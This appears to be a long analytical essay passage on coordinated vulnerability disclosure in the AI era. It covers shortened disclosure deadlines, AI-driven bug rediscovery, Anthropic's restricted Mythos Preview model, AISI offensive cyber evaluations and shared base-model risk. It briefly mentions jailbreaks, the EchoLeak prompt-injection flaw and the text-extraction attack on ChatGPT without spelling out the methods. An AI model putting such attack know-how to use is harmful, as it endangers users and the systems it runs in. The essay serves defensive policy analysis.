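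When a router's maker has gone out of business, nobody will write a patch, so a published exploit works for as long as people keep using the router. A 90-day disclosure deadline doesn't help, because there is no vendor left to pressure. Someone who finds such a bug is in much the same position as someone who discovers a dangerous AI capability, except that the router's owners can throw the router away. It is worth telling them to do so, and the warning doesn't need to include a working exploit.

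## Is software disclosure itself still working?

On 13 November 2026, Project Zero abandoned the 90-plus-30-day timetable that PaperView's researcher had followed. Silvanovich (2026) announced the change in *Policy and Disclosure* and called the old pace "clearly insufficient" now that language models help attackers find and exploit vulnerabilities. Anthropic, whose models find bugs in other people's software, shortened its own deadlines three days later.

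Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, had already argued that AI was undermining the 90-day window. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* retells his argument, which lists four assumptions behind the window:

- The finder is probably the only person who has spotted the bug.
- Anyone else who finds it will take their time.
- The vendor has a comfortable head start in writing the patch.
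- After the patch comes out, attackers need days or weeks to build an exploit from it.

### Eleven reports of one bug

RAND's study of 207 exploits suggests that it used to be rare for two people to find the same bug. A quarter of the vulnerabilities became public within about 18 months, which at a constant rate is just under 5% in any 90 days. The true rate of rediscovery was probably higher, because this figure leaves out anyone who found a bug and kept it secret.

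In April 2026 Anand reported a flaw that let customers of an online store check out without paying, and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. An employee who sorted the reports told him that once somebody finds a bug with an AI tool, nearly identical reports arrive within days. Anand wonders how many other people found the flaw and said nothing. This is a single anecdote, and many people would look for a way to shop for free, so we can't infer from it how often people rediscover bugs in general.

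Google has seen a similar pattern across many more bugs. According to Google's *Expanding Transparency*, its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, now gets 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. If total reports also grew 15-fold, though, any one report is no more likely to be a duplicate than before. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve, but gives no figure. Rediscovery has probably become more common, but it is hard to say by how much.

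Whether coordinated disclosure still works probably also depends on how much it cost to find the bug. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a message to an open-source security mailing list, Dahlman (2026) distinguishes a bug found by running a small model on a desktop computer from one that cost Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars in computing. Almost anyone can repeat the cheap search. Few people can afford the expensive one today, but its price will fall too.

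### An embargo that lasted a few hours

A second finder does less harm if the vendor can still finish the patch first. In late April 2026, a team called Xint Code published Copy Fail, a flaw it had found in the core of the Linux operating system with a one-hour AI scan. A 732-byte script could take full control of a machine running almost any version of Linux released since 2017. The Decoder reported that within days, Iranian attackers were using the flaw to hijack servers and flood other systems with traffic.

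A week later the researcher Hyunwoo Kim disclosed a Linux vulnerability called Dirty Frag. He had agreed a five-day embargo with the makers of Linux distributions so they could prepare patches together. Others had independently found the same class of vulnerability and published it within hours. No distribution had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

The Decoder doesn't say whether those other people used AI. Many researchers may also have started looking for similar bugs after Copy Fail was published, which would have made Dirty Frag unusually hard to keep secret. One broken embargo is weak evidence about embargoes in general, especially since the ones that hold rarely make the news.

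Several finders can keep an embargo if they all report to the maintainers. The security firm Calif used an OpenAI model to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. Another firm, Wiz, independently found the same flaw and a second one. The response to both flaws took two months, and Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, mentions no leak during that time.

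The vendor's head start is also shrinking because maintainers have too much to fix. Around the start of 2020, according to Security Magazine, Project Zero said that vendors took no more than 90 days to fix 97.7% of the bugs it reported. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the bugs its models have found in open-source software. By 2 November it had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of those vulnerabilities, or about 12%.

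The two percentages are not directly comparable. Many of Anthropic's reports may have been recent, and open-source projects often rely on volunteers. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some may be false alarms. But outside firms judged 94% of the findings they reviewed to be real, which suggests that false alarms explain only a small part of the gap.

Some confirmed bugs have not reached the people who could fix them. The outside firms confirmed 6,009 findings, of which Anthropic had reported 1,862. Anthropic says human review limits how many bugs it can report. An unreported bug is riskier than one under embargo, because attackers may rediscover it while nobody is preparing a patch.

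### From patch to exploit in half an hour

Project Zero's extra 30-day wait before publishing a bug's technical details (Willis, 2021) helps only if attackers need those details to understand the bug. They can often learn enough by comparing the patched code with the old code.

Anand tried this with security patches for React, a widely used framework for building websites. He had a working exploit in 30 minutes with a language model's help. The Decoder says experienced engineers used to need days for the same work, but it offers no measurements. Anand is also unusually skilled. His team reached the finals of a leading hacking competition three times in a row, so an ordinary criminal might take longer. His result is also weak evidence of how long other patches would take.

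Silvanovich goes further and recommends assuming that attackers need no time, which she calls a reasonable but imperfect model. On that assumption, withholding the details for a month after the patch protects hardly anyone and may give users a false sense of security. Organisations install patches so slowly that many would be exposed for weeks even if no researcher published anything.

Faster exploits also worsen an older problem. Willis pointed out in 2025 that a project may have a fix long before the products that include its code deliver it to users. If PaperView's developers published their patch, an attacker could study it while people who got PaperView through a Linux distribution were still waiting for an update.

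The researcher's account may still help attackers who can't work out the bug from the patch even when they use a model. Project Zero and Anthropic differ on how much this matters.

### The new deadlines

Under its new "Full X" rule, Project Zero will publish a bug X days after the report, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets deadlines by severity, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* gives the remaining terms.

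| | Old terms | New terms |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero's deadline | 90 days | 90 days for now, 60 from 2 February 2027, and 30 from 3 January 2028 |
| Project Zero's wait after a patch | 30 days | No separate wait |
| Anthropic's deadline | 90 days | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest, for bugs reported from 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic's wait after a patch | 45 days | 30 days |
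| Anthropic's wait before asking an outside coordinator to help with a silent maintainer | 30 days | 15 days |

Project Zero doesn't vary its deadline by severity because a bug's severity affects how much harm it can do, not how likely attackers are to find it. That is true, but the possible harm also affects how urgently a vendor should act. Anthropic's approach lets maintainers with limited time fix the worst bugs first. However, it requires people to agree on how severe a bug is, and Project Zero wants fewer negotiations now that it finds several bugs a week in products where it used to find a few a year.

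PaperView's volunteers received their report on 2 March and released a patch 49 days later. Under a 30-day deadline, the researcher would have published on 1 April, 19 days before the patch. The volunteers might have worked faster if they had known about such a deadline, and the main question about any shorter deadline is whether the people writing the patch can work faster.

A simple model shows how the answer depends on rediscovery. Suppose a vendor normally takes 60 days to fix a bug. With a 30-day deadline, the vendor either finishes in 30 days or still takes 60, in which case the details are public for the last 30 days before the patch. If attackers find the bug at a constant rate *h* per day, they know about it for an average of *T* − (1 − e^(−*hT*))/*h* days during the first *T* days of secrecy. The table uses invented rates to give the average time that attackers know about the bug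 before it is patched.

| What happens | Attackers have a 5% chance of finding the bug in 90 days | Attackers have a 50% chance of finding it in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| The bug stays private and the vendor fixes it after 60 days | 1 day | 28 days |
| The vendor meets the 30-day deadline | Less than 1 day | 8 days |
| The vendor misses the deadline and fixes the bug after 60 days | 30 days | 38 days |

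At the lower rate of rediscovery, the shorter deadline reduces average exposure only if the vendor meets it more than 97% of the time, while at the higher rate about 36% is enough. The model is too favourable to short deadlines, though, because it counts one attacker who secretly knows of a flaw as equal to a published account that every attacker can read, and it leaves out any harm from a rushed patch.

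Before choosing its schedule, Project Zero consulted the vendors to whom it reports the most bugs. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), the vendors mainly feared that a sudden change would expose unfixed bugs while they were still improving their process for fixing them. They also thought a harsh deadline might push them to fix bugs reported by Project Zero before more severe ones reported by others, and that some vendors might give up. Project Zero responded by phasing in the change over more than a year. It still sees some short-term value in secrecy.

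Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys gives a blunter defence in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*. He accepts the vendors' objection as fair, but says the alternative was to let attackers set the deadline. Security researcher Marcus Hutchins says in ITPro that more pressure may eventually make maintainers burn out and give up. Both could be right, since volunteer projects usually can't hire more engineers the way a large company can.

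Deadlines also work only if the finder is willing to publish. VulnCheck, which analyses vulnerabilities, noted earlier in 2026 that ten of Anthropic's findings had passed the 90-day deadline without publication, and that 168 more would reach it within a month. In November, while announcing shorter deadlines for future reports, Anthropic gave maintainers another 30 days on serious bugs that were already overdue. This was probably sensible, because although publishing one unfixed bug puts pressure on a slow vendor, publishing hundreds at once would mostly endanger users. But maintainers who see the finder hesitate have less reason to take the next deadline seriously.

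### Too many reports

The CVE catalogue gained 48,171 entries in 2025, or 132 a day. Jerry Gamblin of Cisco calculated that the average had reached 174 a day by mid-April 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*. An association of security response teams had forecast 50,000 new entries for all of 2026, while Gamblin expected 70,135.

By November, according to ITPro, VulnCheck's count for the year had reached 100,000, more than double its total for 2025. If VulnCheck counts roughly what CVE counts, both forecasts were much too low. People may be finding old bugs that nobody had looked for, and many of those bugs may be minor, so the increase doesn't show that software became twice as dangerous in a year.

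Maintainers also have to read reports about bugs that don't exist. Apple has limited how many reports a researcher may submit and imposed a 30-day waiting period, although researchers can ask for a higher limit. According to The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported*, which retells a Financial Times article, these restrictions stopped the Italian start-up Bynario from reporting a flaw that could give attackers full control of a Mac. Its chief executive, who had an interest in a high estimate, put the flaw's black-market value at $100,000 to $200,000. Apple later contacted the company. This single case doesn't show how often the restrictions block reports of real flaws.

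A cap like Apple's treats careful and careless researchers alike. Finders can help more by checking reports before they send them. OpenAI says in *Patch the Planet* (2026) that security engineers review its models' findings first and that the project helps maintainers find bugs and write patches. Anthropic promised in *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) to agree on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it a large number of reports. A slower pace leaves more known bugs waiting, but a project with two volunteers can't fix a hundred bugs at once.

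It is unclear whether the flood will last, and neither of the following forecasts can be checked yet. Clive Robinson, commenting on Schneier's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026), expects a large initial workload followed by a much lower rate, because AI is mostly finding easy bugs that companies neglected for years. But Dahlman argues that developers who use language models will keep adding new bugs, because the models have become much better at writing working code than secure code.

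### Do embargoes still make sense?

Some maintainers have begun to ask whether they should keep AI-found bugs secret. In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who works on several open-source projects, told the same mailing list that he was "sorely tempted" to assume anyone could rediscover such bugs and to stop using embargoes for them. He also worried that maintainers who used commercial language models to write patches might leak the bugs into the models' training data. Dahlman thought this risk was small, because embargoes arranged through the relevant lists last at most 14 days, much less time than it takes to train a new model.

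Bachmeyer (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, adds that secrecy can itself delay the patch. PaperView's volunteers, for example, had to work in a private copy of the code, where most people who might have helped could not see the problem. Bachmeyer suggests treating duplicate reports as a sign that a bug is almost public, and as a reason to end the embargo and fix the bug faster. Another participant, Alan Coopersmith, said that other overwhelmed projects seemed to agree with Stanley, pointing to the Linux kernel's guidance on security bugs and a presentation by maintainers of internet address software.

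Dahlman replies that ending an embargo does not reduce the amount of work. It forces maintainers to drop what they are doing and respond to a public emergency, which slows everything else. He would save such interruptions for bugs that attackers are about to use. This seems the better default for a bug that only one person has reported after an expensive search. Bachmeyer's rule is more convincing once there are several reports of the same bug.

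Others defend coordination more broadly. *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (Fox, 2026), written for the Linux company Red Hat, argues that AI's speed doesn't remove the need for a process based on people and trust. Melissa Hathaway, whose article Schneier summarises, wants governments, vendors and infrastructure operators to coordinate nationally and internationally. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) still tells maintainers that a private report gives them a head start and time to check the problem.

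OpenAI drew on the PHP response to propose a process for critical flaws in widely used software. Zorz describes its five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the bug and build a fix. They also use AI models to look for ways around the fix and for related bugs.
2. Organisations that need time to prepare receive early notice. A hosting company might test a temporary defence, for example, while a security company writes rules to block the attack.
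3. The responders inform governments. For PHP, these included American agencies and international partners.
4. Once the fix and the publication plan are settled, maintainers tell more distributors and operators.
5. After the patch comes out, the responders publish guidance and help operators install it.

An organisation's place in this order depends on whom it protects, how long it needs and whether it can keep a secret. Maintainers make the final decision. Telling people in stages means the largest group has to keep the secret for the shortest time. OpenAI has not decided how long the whole process should take and has asked maintainers and others for advice.

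This plan and the 30-day deadlines conflict less than they seem to. If a bug affects a single product, only one vendor has to act, and a short deadline may hurry that vendor. If it affects thousands of products, hurrying one maintainer achieves little if everyone else is unprepared. Anthropic's new policy allows for this by negotiating the timetable for critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update, and Project Zero makes rare exceptions for hardware.

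### Copying the timetable into AI

The researchers who extracted text from ChatGPT gave OpenAI 90 days' notice, the software standard at the time, as did those who recovered part of its other models. Anyone who copies that period today would be using one that Project Zero and Anthropic now consider too long for software. Software's new 30-day period may not suit AI either.

For a flaw in a hosted model, how quickly attackers can study a patch hardly matters, because they never receive the patched code to compare with the old version. The chance that someone else will find the same flaw matters much more, particularly for jailbreaks. This is a reason to report quickly and to expect some temporary protection within days or weeks.

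A complete repair may take much longer, as with EchoLeak, which took five months. The finder could set an early deadline for a temporary measure, such as a filter or a restriction on what Copilot may read, and a later date for publishing the details. If other people reported the same flaw, the finder could publish sooner.

Project Zero's new policy also stops disputes over whether a bug is fixed from affecting the publication date. Vendors and researchers have often had such disputes, and Help Net Security reports that Project Zero expects more as vendors try remedies other than patches. Project Zero will still say whether it thinks a bug is fixed. Similar disputes would be common in AI, where a developer that blocks one wording of a jailbreak could argue for months that it has fixed the problem. A set publication date would keep that argument from delaying disclosure, but publishing a jailbreak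 that still works could do serious harm, so the researcher might have to leave out the working prompt.

Shorter deadlines help least with capability findings such as voice imitation, where there is no vendor to hurry. But because rediscovery is more frequent, researchers can no longer count on having a year before someone else publishes, so they should warn banks and other defenders as early as possible. Rediscovery also affects whom they can tell in confidence. The group that studied redesigned toxins confided in anyone who could quickly have repeated the experiment. As AI tools improve, more people will be able to do that, and a group following the same rule would have to confide in all of them.

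## Can holding back a model work as an embargo?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not release to the public. The company said the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people, and that maintainers of important software needed to use it first. The plan to give them early access, called Project Glasswing, is the fullest attempt so far to apply coordinated vulnerability disclosure to a capability instead of a bug.

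### Who got the model

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to Mythos Preview. They were to use it for defence, by searching their own systems and open-source code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (words or parts of words) of input and $125 per million of output.

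On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in industries the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements first, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

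Reuters' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026) reports that the terms changed on 18 May to let partners share what they learned with others who might have similar vulnerabilities. Software embargoes usually allow such sharing from the start.

### One capability, thousands of bugs

Someone with a capability finding often has nobody to warn. Mythos Preview was different because Anthropic could use the model to list the bugs that an attacker with a similar model would find. Each bug was in a particular program, and most of those programs had a maintainer, so Anthropic could report the bugs one at a time, as PaperView's researcher did. The CDDC proposal had described the same approach for power grids two years earlier.

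One of the bugs let anyone crash a computer running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, just by connecting to it. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) traced the fix in OpenBSD's public records. The maintainers had patched the roughly 27-year-old code on 25 March, 13 days before the announcement, so Anthropic could describe the bug openly.

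Many of the other bugs had no patch yet. Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of each finding so that it could later show it had found them, without revealing them now. A hash is a string of characters computed from a document. Anyone with the document can recompute the hash, but nobody can feasibly recover the document from the hash. When Anthropic publishes a finding, readers can check it against the hash to make sure the company has not rewritten it.

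Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes how the company lists the hashes in a public ledger and adds details in stages. Each entry contains only a hash and a date until the maintainer has heard about the bug. Anthropic adds severity ratings once it has sent the report, then adds the project's name and the type of bug when the disclosure period ends.

In 2018, Brundage and colleagues hoped for a way to credit researchers with a discovery while keeping it secret, and hashes come close. But a hash doesn't show that a bug is real. Anthropic also notes that the dates in the ledger come from its own records and can be earlier than the day a hash first appeared there, so outsiders can be sure of a date only if they saved a copy.

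### Found and fixed

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their own software, according to Anthropic's first update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic did not give a total for those fixed. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing the model.

The figures for open-source software are more complete. According to the website Mostly Serious, Anthropic said at the launch that maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the vulnerabilities Mythos Preview had found. The table gives later counts. The May and November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard, and the August figures come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), by Garrity of VulnCheck.

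| Date in 2026 | Candidates | Reported to maintainers | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| Late August | 26,153 | About 2,300 in the ledger | 421 on the dashboard, 202 in the ledger |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 |

A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude has produced, before a person has checked it, so the second column isn't a count of confirmed bugs. Garrity could not reconcile the two August figures for patches. The figures may differ partly because the ledger gives a bug's details only when its disclosure period ends, which can be weeks after the patch.

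Between May and November, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and patched about three bugs a day. Reported bugs without a known patch grew from about 1,500 to 4,458. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear them even if Anthropic sent no more. The real backlog is probably smaller, partly because maintainers sometimes fix a bug without announcing it.

Maintainers gave priority to the worst bugs. By 22 May they had patched 75 of the 530 bugs that Anthropic counted as high or critical severity (14%), but only about 2% of the others. Anthropic says a serious bug takes two weeks to patch on average, though that figure presumably leaves out bugs nobody has fixed yet. Some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly.

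Companies repaired their own code much faster than open-source projects did. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans code and suggests repairs, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities using a weaker model. Anthropic says the difference is mostly because open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers.

Other people fixed some of the bugs before Anthropic reported them. Garrity counted 18 findings that already had a patch when Anthropic told the maintainers. The number is small, but he expects it to grow as unreported findings get older.

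### An embargo without a patch

PaperView's embargo could end because a patch removed the bug. Patching can't end an embargo on Mythos Preview, since programmers will keep writing new bugs that the model can find.

The model can also exploit bugs that vendors have already fixed. Willison quotes results from a test on vulnerabilities in Firefox 147, all of which Mozilla had patched in Firefox 148. Mythos Preview produced a working exploit 181 times, while Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Exploits like these threaten anyone who has not updated, and finding more bugs does not protect them.

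Anthropic made general release depend on safeguards instead of patches. On 2 June it wrote that it did not have safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of such a model's cyber abilities, and that it knew of no other developer that did. A week later Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) covered the launch of Claude Fable 5, a public model with deliberately cautious restrictions. Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Axios that the restrictions might also divert some legitimate security work from the model.

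Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that Fable 5 made the company's most capable model broadly available but blocked cyber work that could serve either attack or defence. Selected organisations could use Mythos 5, which didn't have those blocks, although a US government directive interrupted access to both models. The public therefore got most of the model's abilities two months after the first announcement, when the great majority of reported bugs had no patch, while the restriction on its cyber abilities has no end date.

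### How long the head start was

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can attack computers. One of its exercises, The Last Ones, simulates a company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the exercise, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*.

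OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then completed it in 2 of 10 attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* dates both models' advances to April 2026, so Anthropic's clear lead over its closest rival lasted less than a month.

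A newer version of Mythos Preview did better in May, finishing The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for GPT-5.5. Ten attempts are too few to rank models this close together. AISI also recorded the first completion of a second exercise, an attack on an industrial control system. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks such abilities increasingly emerge as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, any leading developer may reach them without trying to.

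A second company with the same ability doesn't necessarily end the embargo. When Calif and Wiz found the same PHP flaw, both reported it privately and it stayed secret. OpenAI could likewise restrict its own models. Axios reports that by June OpenAI was vetting security researchers and organisations before giving them access to its more capable cyber models, and in September it released GPT-6 Astra with its cyber functions restricted.

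An open-weight model of similar ability would end the embargo, because nobody can vet the people who download it or stop them from removing its safeguards. AISI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. It was a little under seven months behind on the simulated networks. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

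If open-weight models took four to seven months to match Mythos Preview, they would do so between early August and early November 2026. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, guessed it would take six months in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Anthropic said in June that it expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months.

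AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump of April 2026. Some evidence suggests they will take longer, at least to write exploits equally well. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, which set a new record for open-weight models on offensive cyber tasks but remained far behind the leading American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits.

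Four months is long enough to deal with one bug. Verizon found that organisations typically take 43 days to install urgent fixes everywhere. If the patch itself takes two weeks, a bug reported in mid-April could be gone from a typical organisation by mid-June. But even seven months was far too short for the whole list, since most of the reported open-source bugs still had no known patch on 2 November.

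Delaying the model longer would help mainly if maintainers could patch faster. Anthropic accepted this in June, when it said it would shift its support from finding bugs to fixing them. In August it offered $35 million in credits to organisations helping to secure open-source software. Credits can pay for a model to write patches, but they don't give volunteer maintainers more time to check them.

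### Was the danger exaggerated?

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He also objected that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. The company did stand to gain, since calling a model too dangerous to release advertises how capable it is, and partners who came to rely on the model would eventually have to pay for it.

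Willison agreed that such announcements are great publicity, but he thought the caution was justified. He quoted Greg Kroah-Hartman, who works on Linux, and Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer program curl. Both had recently started to receive many good bug reports written with AI. Their experience shows that AI tools find real bugs, but it is weak evidence about Mythos in particular, because they were talking about AI reports in general.

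AISI's tests are better evidence because Anthropic did not run them. On the expert-level tasks, Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 52.4% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 48.6%. Schneier's denial is therefore too strong if it covers attack skills in general, although GPT-5.5 soon did as well as Mythos Preview. The tests don't settle how dangerous Mythos Preview would be in practice, because the simulated networks had no active defenders.

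In April, *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier, 2026) pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic knew how many false alarms Mythos Preview produced. By 22 May, people had checked 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. About 91% were real vulnerabilities, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. Garrity found a similar gap among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%, though maintainers may sometimes play down bugs in their own code.

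Results also vary between projects. Stenberg received five findings about curl, and one was a vulnerability. The evidence supports Anthropic's claim that the model finds many real vulnerabilities, but the counts of serious ones should probably be reduced by about 40% where only the model has rated them.

### The defenders outside

In June Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. About 200 organisations had access to Mythos Preview. According to Axios, organisations had spent the previous two months lobbying for access.

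Schneier thought it sensible to start with the largest vendors. Language models do best on software like the code they were trained on, which includes major browsers and the Linux kernel. The vendors of such software could patch it first. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, so a maintainer could receive a bug report without access to the model. A hospital that depends on obscure software may get neither access nor a bug report.

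Embargoes are easier to keep when few people know the secret, but this defence needed many people. In August Anthropic began giving more customers Mythos 5's results without giving them access to the model. A company can have Mythos 5 scan its code and receive a list of vulnerabilities with suggested patches, but it can't ask the model for an exploit. This seems a good compromise if Anthropic can tell whether customers own the code they submit, because a list of unpatched bugs in someone else's program would be very useful to an attacker.

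Individuals have also been able to apply for direct access since 6 October. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers. Independent researchers and open-source maintainers with a paid subscription can apply for the lowest tier by proving their identity, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Organisations that test defences by attacking them need the second tier and must supply more evidence. The highest tier covers attacks on systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

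These changes answer much of the complaint about exclusion, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies and can withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its rules. In a software embargo, the choice of whom to tell depends mostly on who can fix the bug. Platformer also quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who observed that a private company now held powerful exploits for almost every well-known software project. That makes Anthropic an attractive target for thieves. At the launch, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place for this work.

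### Persuasion and biology

Early access to Mythos Preview was useful because defenders could use the model to produce vulnerability reports that maintainers could act on. If a developer built a model that was unusually good at persuading people, the developer could use it to find out which approaches work best, but the results would describe human habits, which no one can patch like software.

Early access might still help where persuasion has to lead to a step that an institution controls, such as a large transfer that a bank can check. Anthropic says Mythos Preview helped one partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after an attacker broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. There is no comparable point at which anyone could check whether a voter has been misled.

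Biology is more promising, but only in part. Before releasing a new biological model, a developer could test it against DNA-screening software, as the Microsoft team did with its redesigned toxins. But that would protect only the DNA-ordering step, and few toxins have anything like a patch.

Restrictions on biological abilities therefore have to work more like a licence than an embargo. Liu's *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* describes a Life Sciences Verification Program that Anthropic runs alongside its cyber programme. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as the public Fable 5.1, with looser safeguards for vetted users in either field. This lets legitimate biologists do their work, but their work doesn't steadily reduce the danger as patching bugs does, so the restriction would have to last as long as the danger. It would also lose most of its effect once an open-weight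 model could do the same things. AISI's estimate of four to seven months covers only cyber abilities, so it can't be used to predict when that might happen.

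## What changes when many products share one base model?

PaperView's flaw affected people who used PaperView, and its volunteers could repair it in one place. Many AI products depend on the same base model, a general model that companies customise and build products from. If the base model has a flaw, dozens of products may have it too, and their makers may not know they share it.

Security researchers call this kind of dependence a monoculture, after the practice of planting one crop that a single disease can destroy. Geer says in *monoculture on the back of the envelope* that the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest was probably the first to apply the word to computers, in 1997.

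### From Windows to hiring

The best-known statement of the argument, *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), warned that the dominance of Microsoft Windows had made most of the world's computers vulnerable to the same attacks at the same time. Worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one machine to the next, could spread quickly because the next machine was very likely running the same software. A spare computer helps if the first one breaks down at random, but not if an attack works on both. Geer and colleagues therefore wanted people to use more than one kind of operating system.

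Geer lost his job at a security consultancy after the report appeared. The trade association that published it had long campaigned against Microsoft's monopoly, although the association said the seven specialists reached their conclusions independently. That campaign is a reason to be careful with the report's accusations against Microsoft, but the point about shared vulnerabilities applies to any dominant supplier.

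Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a monoculture can do harm even when nobody attacks it. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, one after the other. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use a shared algorithm that ranks them more accurately. If both use the algorithm, the second firm hires the next person on the same list, with the same mistakes, instead of getting the independent judgement its own ranking would provide. Under certain conditions, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

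The paradox disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough, because two firms sharing a perfect ranking would hire the two best applicants. The model also doesn't cover security flaws, but it offers a possible reason why companies might all choose the same base model even if they would be better off with some variety.

### Ten products

Suppose ten products each have a 5% chance of a serious failure this year. If the failures are independent, many products are very unlikely to fail together. If all ten use one model and every failure comes from that model, either all fail or none do. The middle column of the table assumes that half of each product's risk comes from the shared model.

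| | Independent products | Half the risk is shared | All the risk is shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| At least one product fails | 40% | 25% | 5% |
| At least three fail | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| All ten fail | About 1 in 10 trillion | 2.5% | 5% |

Someone who uses only one of the products faces the same risk in every column. The difference between columns matters to people who want a backup, such as a hospital that plans to switch to a second product if the first fails. A backup is much less useful when failures are correlated, meaning that the products tend to fail together.

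Attackers choose where to look, but the table treats failures as accidents. Attackers have more reason to look for a flaw if it exposes ten products instead of one, so sharing a model may raise the 5%. Sharing may also lower it, because researchers at ten companies have a reason to examine the same model and report what they find.

### Three ways to share a flaw

**Products can call the same hosted model.** *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used AI agents, which are products that carry out tasks with limited human involvement. Nearly all relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. Some of this concentration is unsurprising, because the index includes agents made by the developers of those models. Each family also contains several models, which may not share every flaw.

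A product can also add its own safeguards. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, expected consumer AI products to have strong protection beyond the base model's, but it jailbroke every product it tested. This shows that the extra protection was weak, but not that the products had inherited the same flaw.

Other flaws are specific to one product. EchoLeak depended on Copilot's access to a company's emails and files, so a product that used the same model without that access would not have leaked them. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, complain that people who test AI focus on models and overlook the systems around them. A finder who makes that mistake may warn a model's developer about a problem that only the product's maker can fix.

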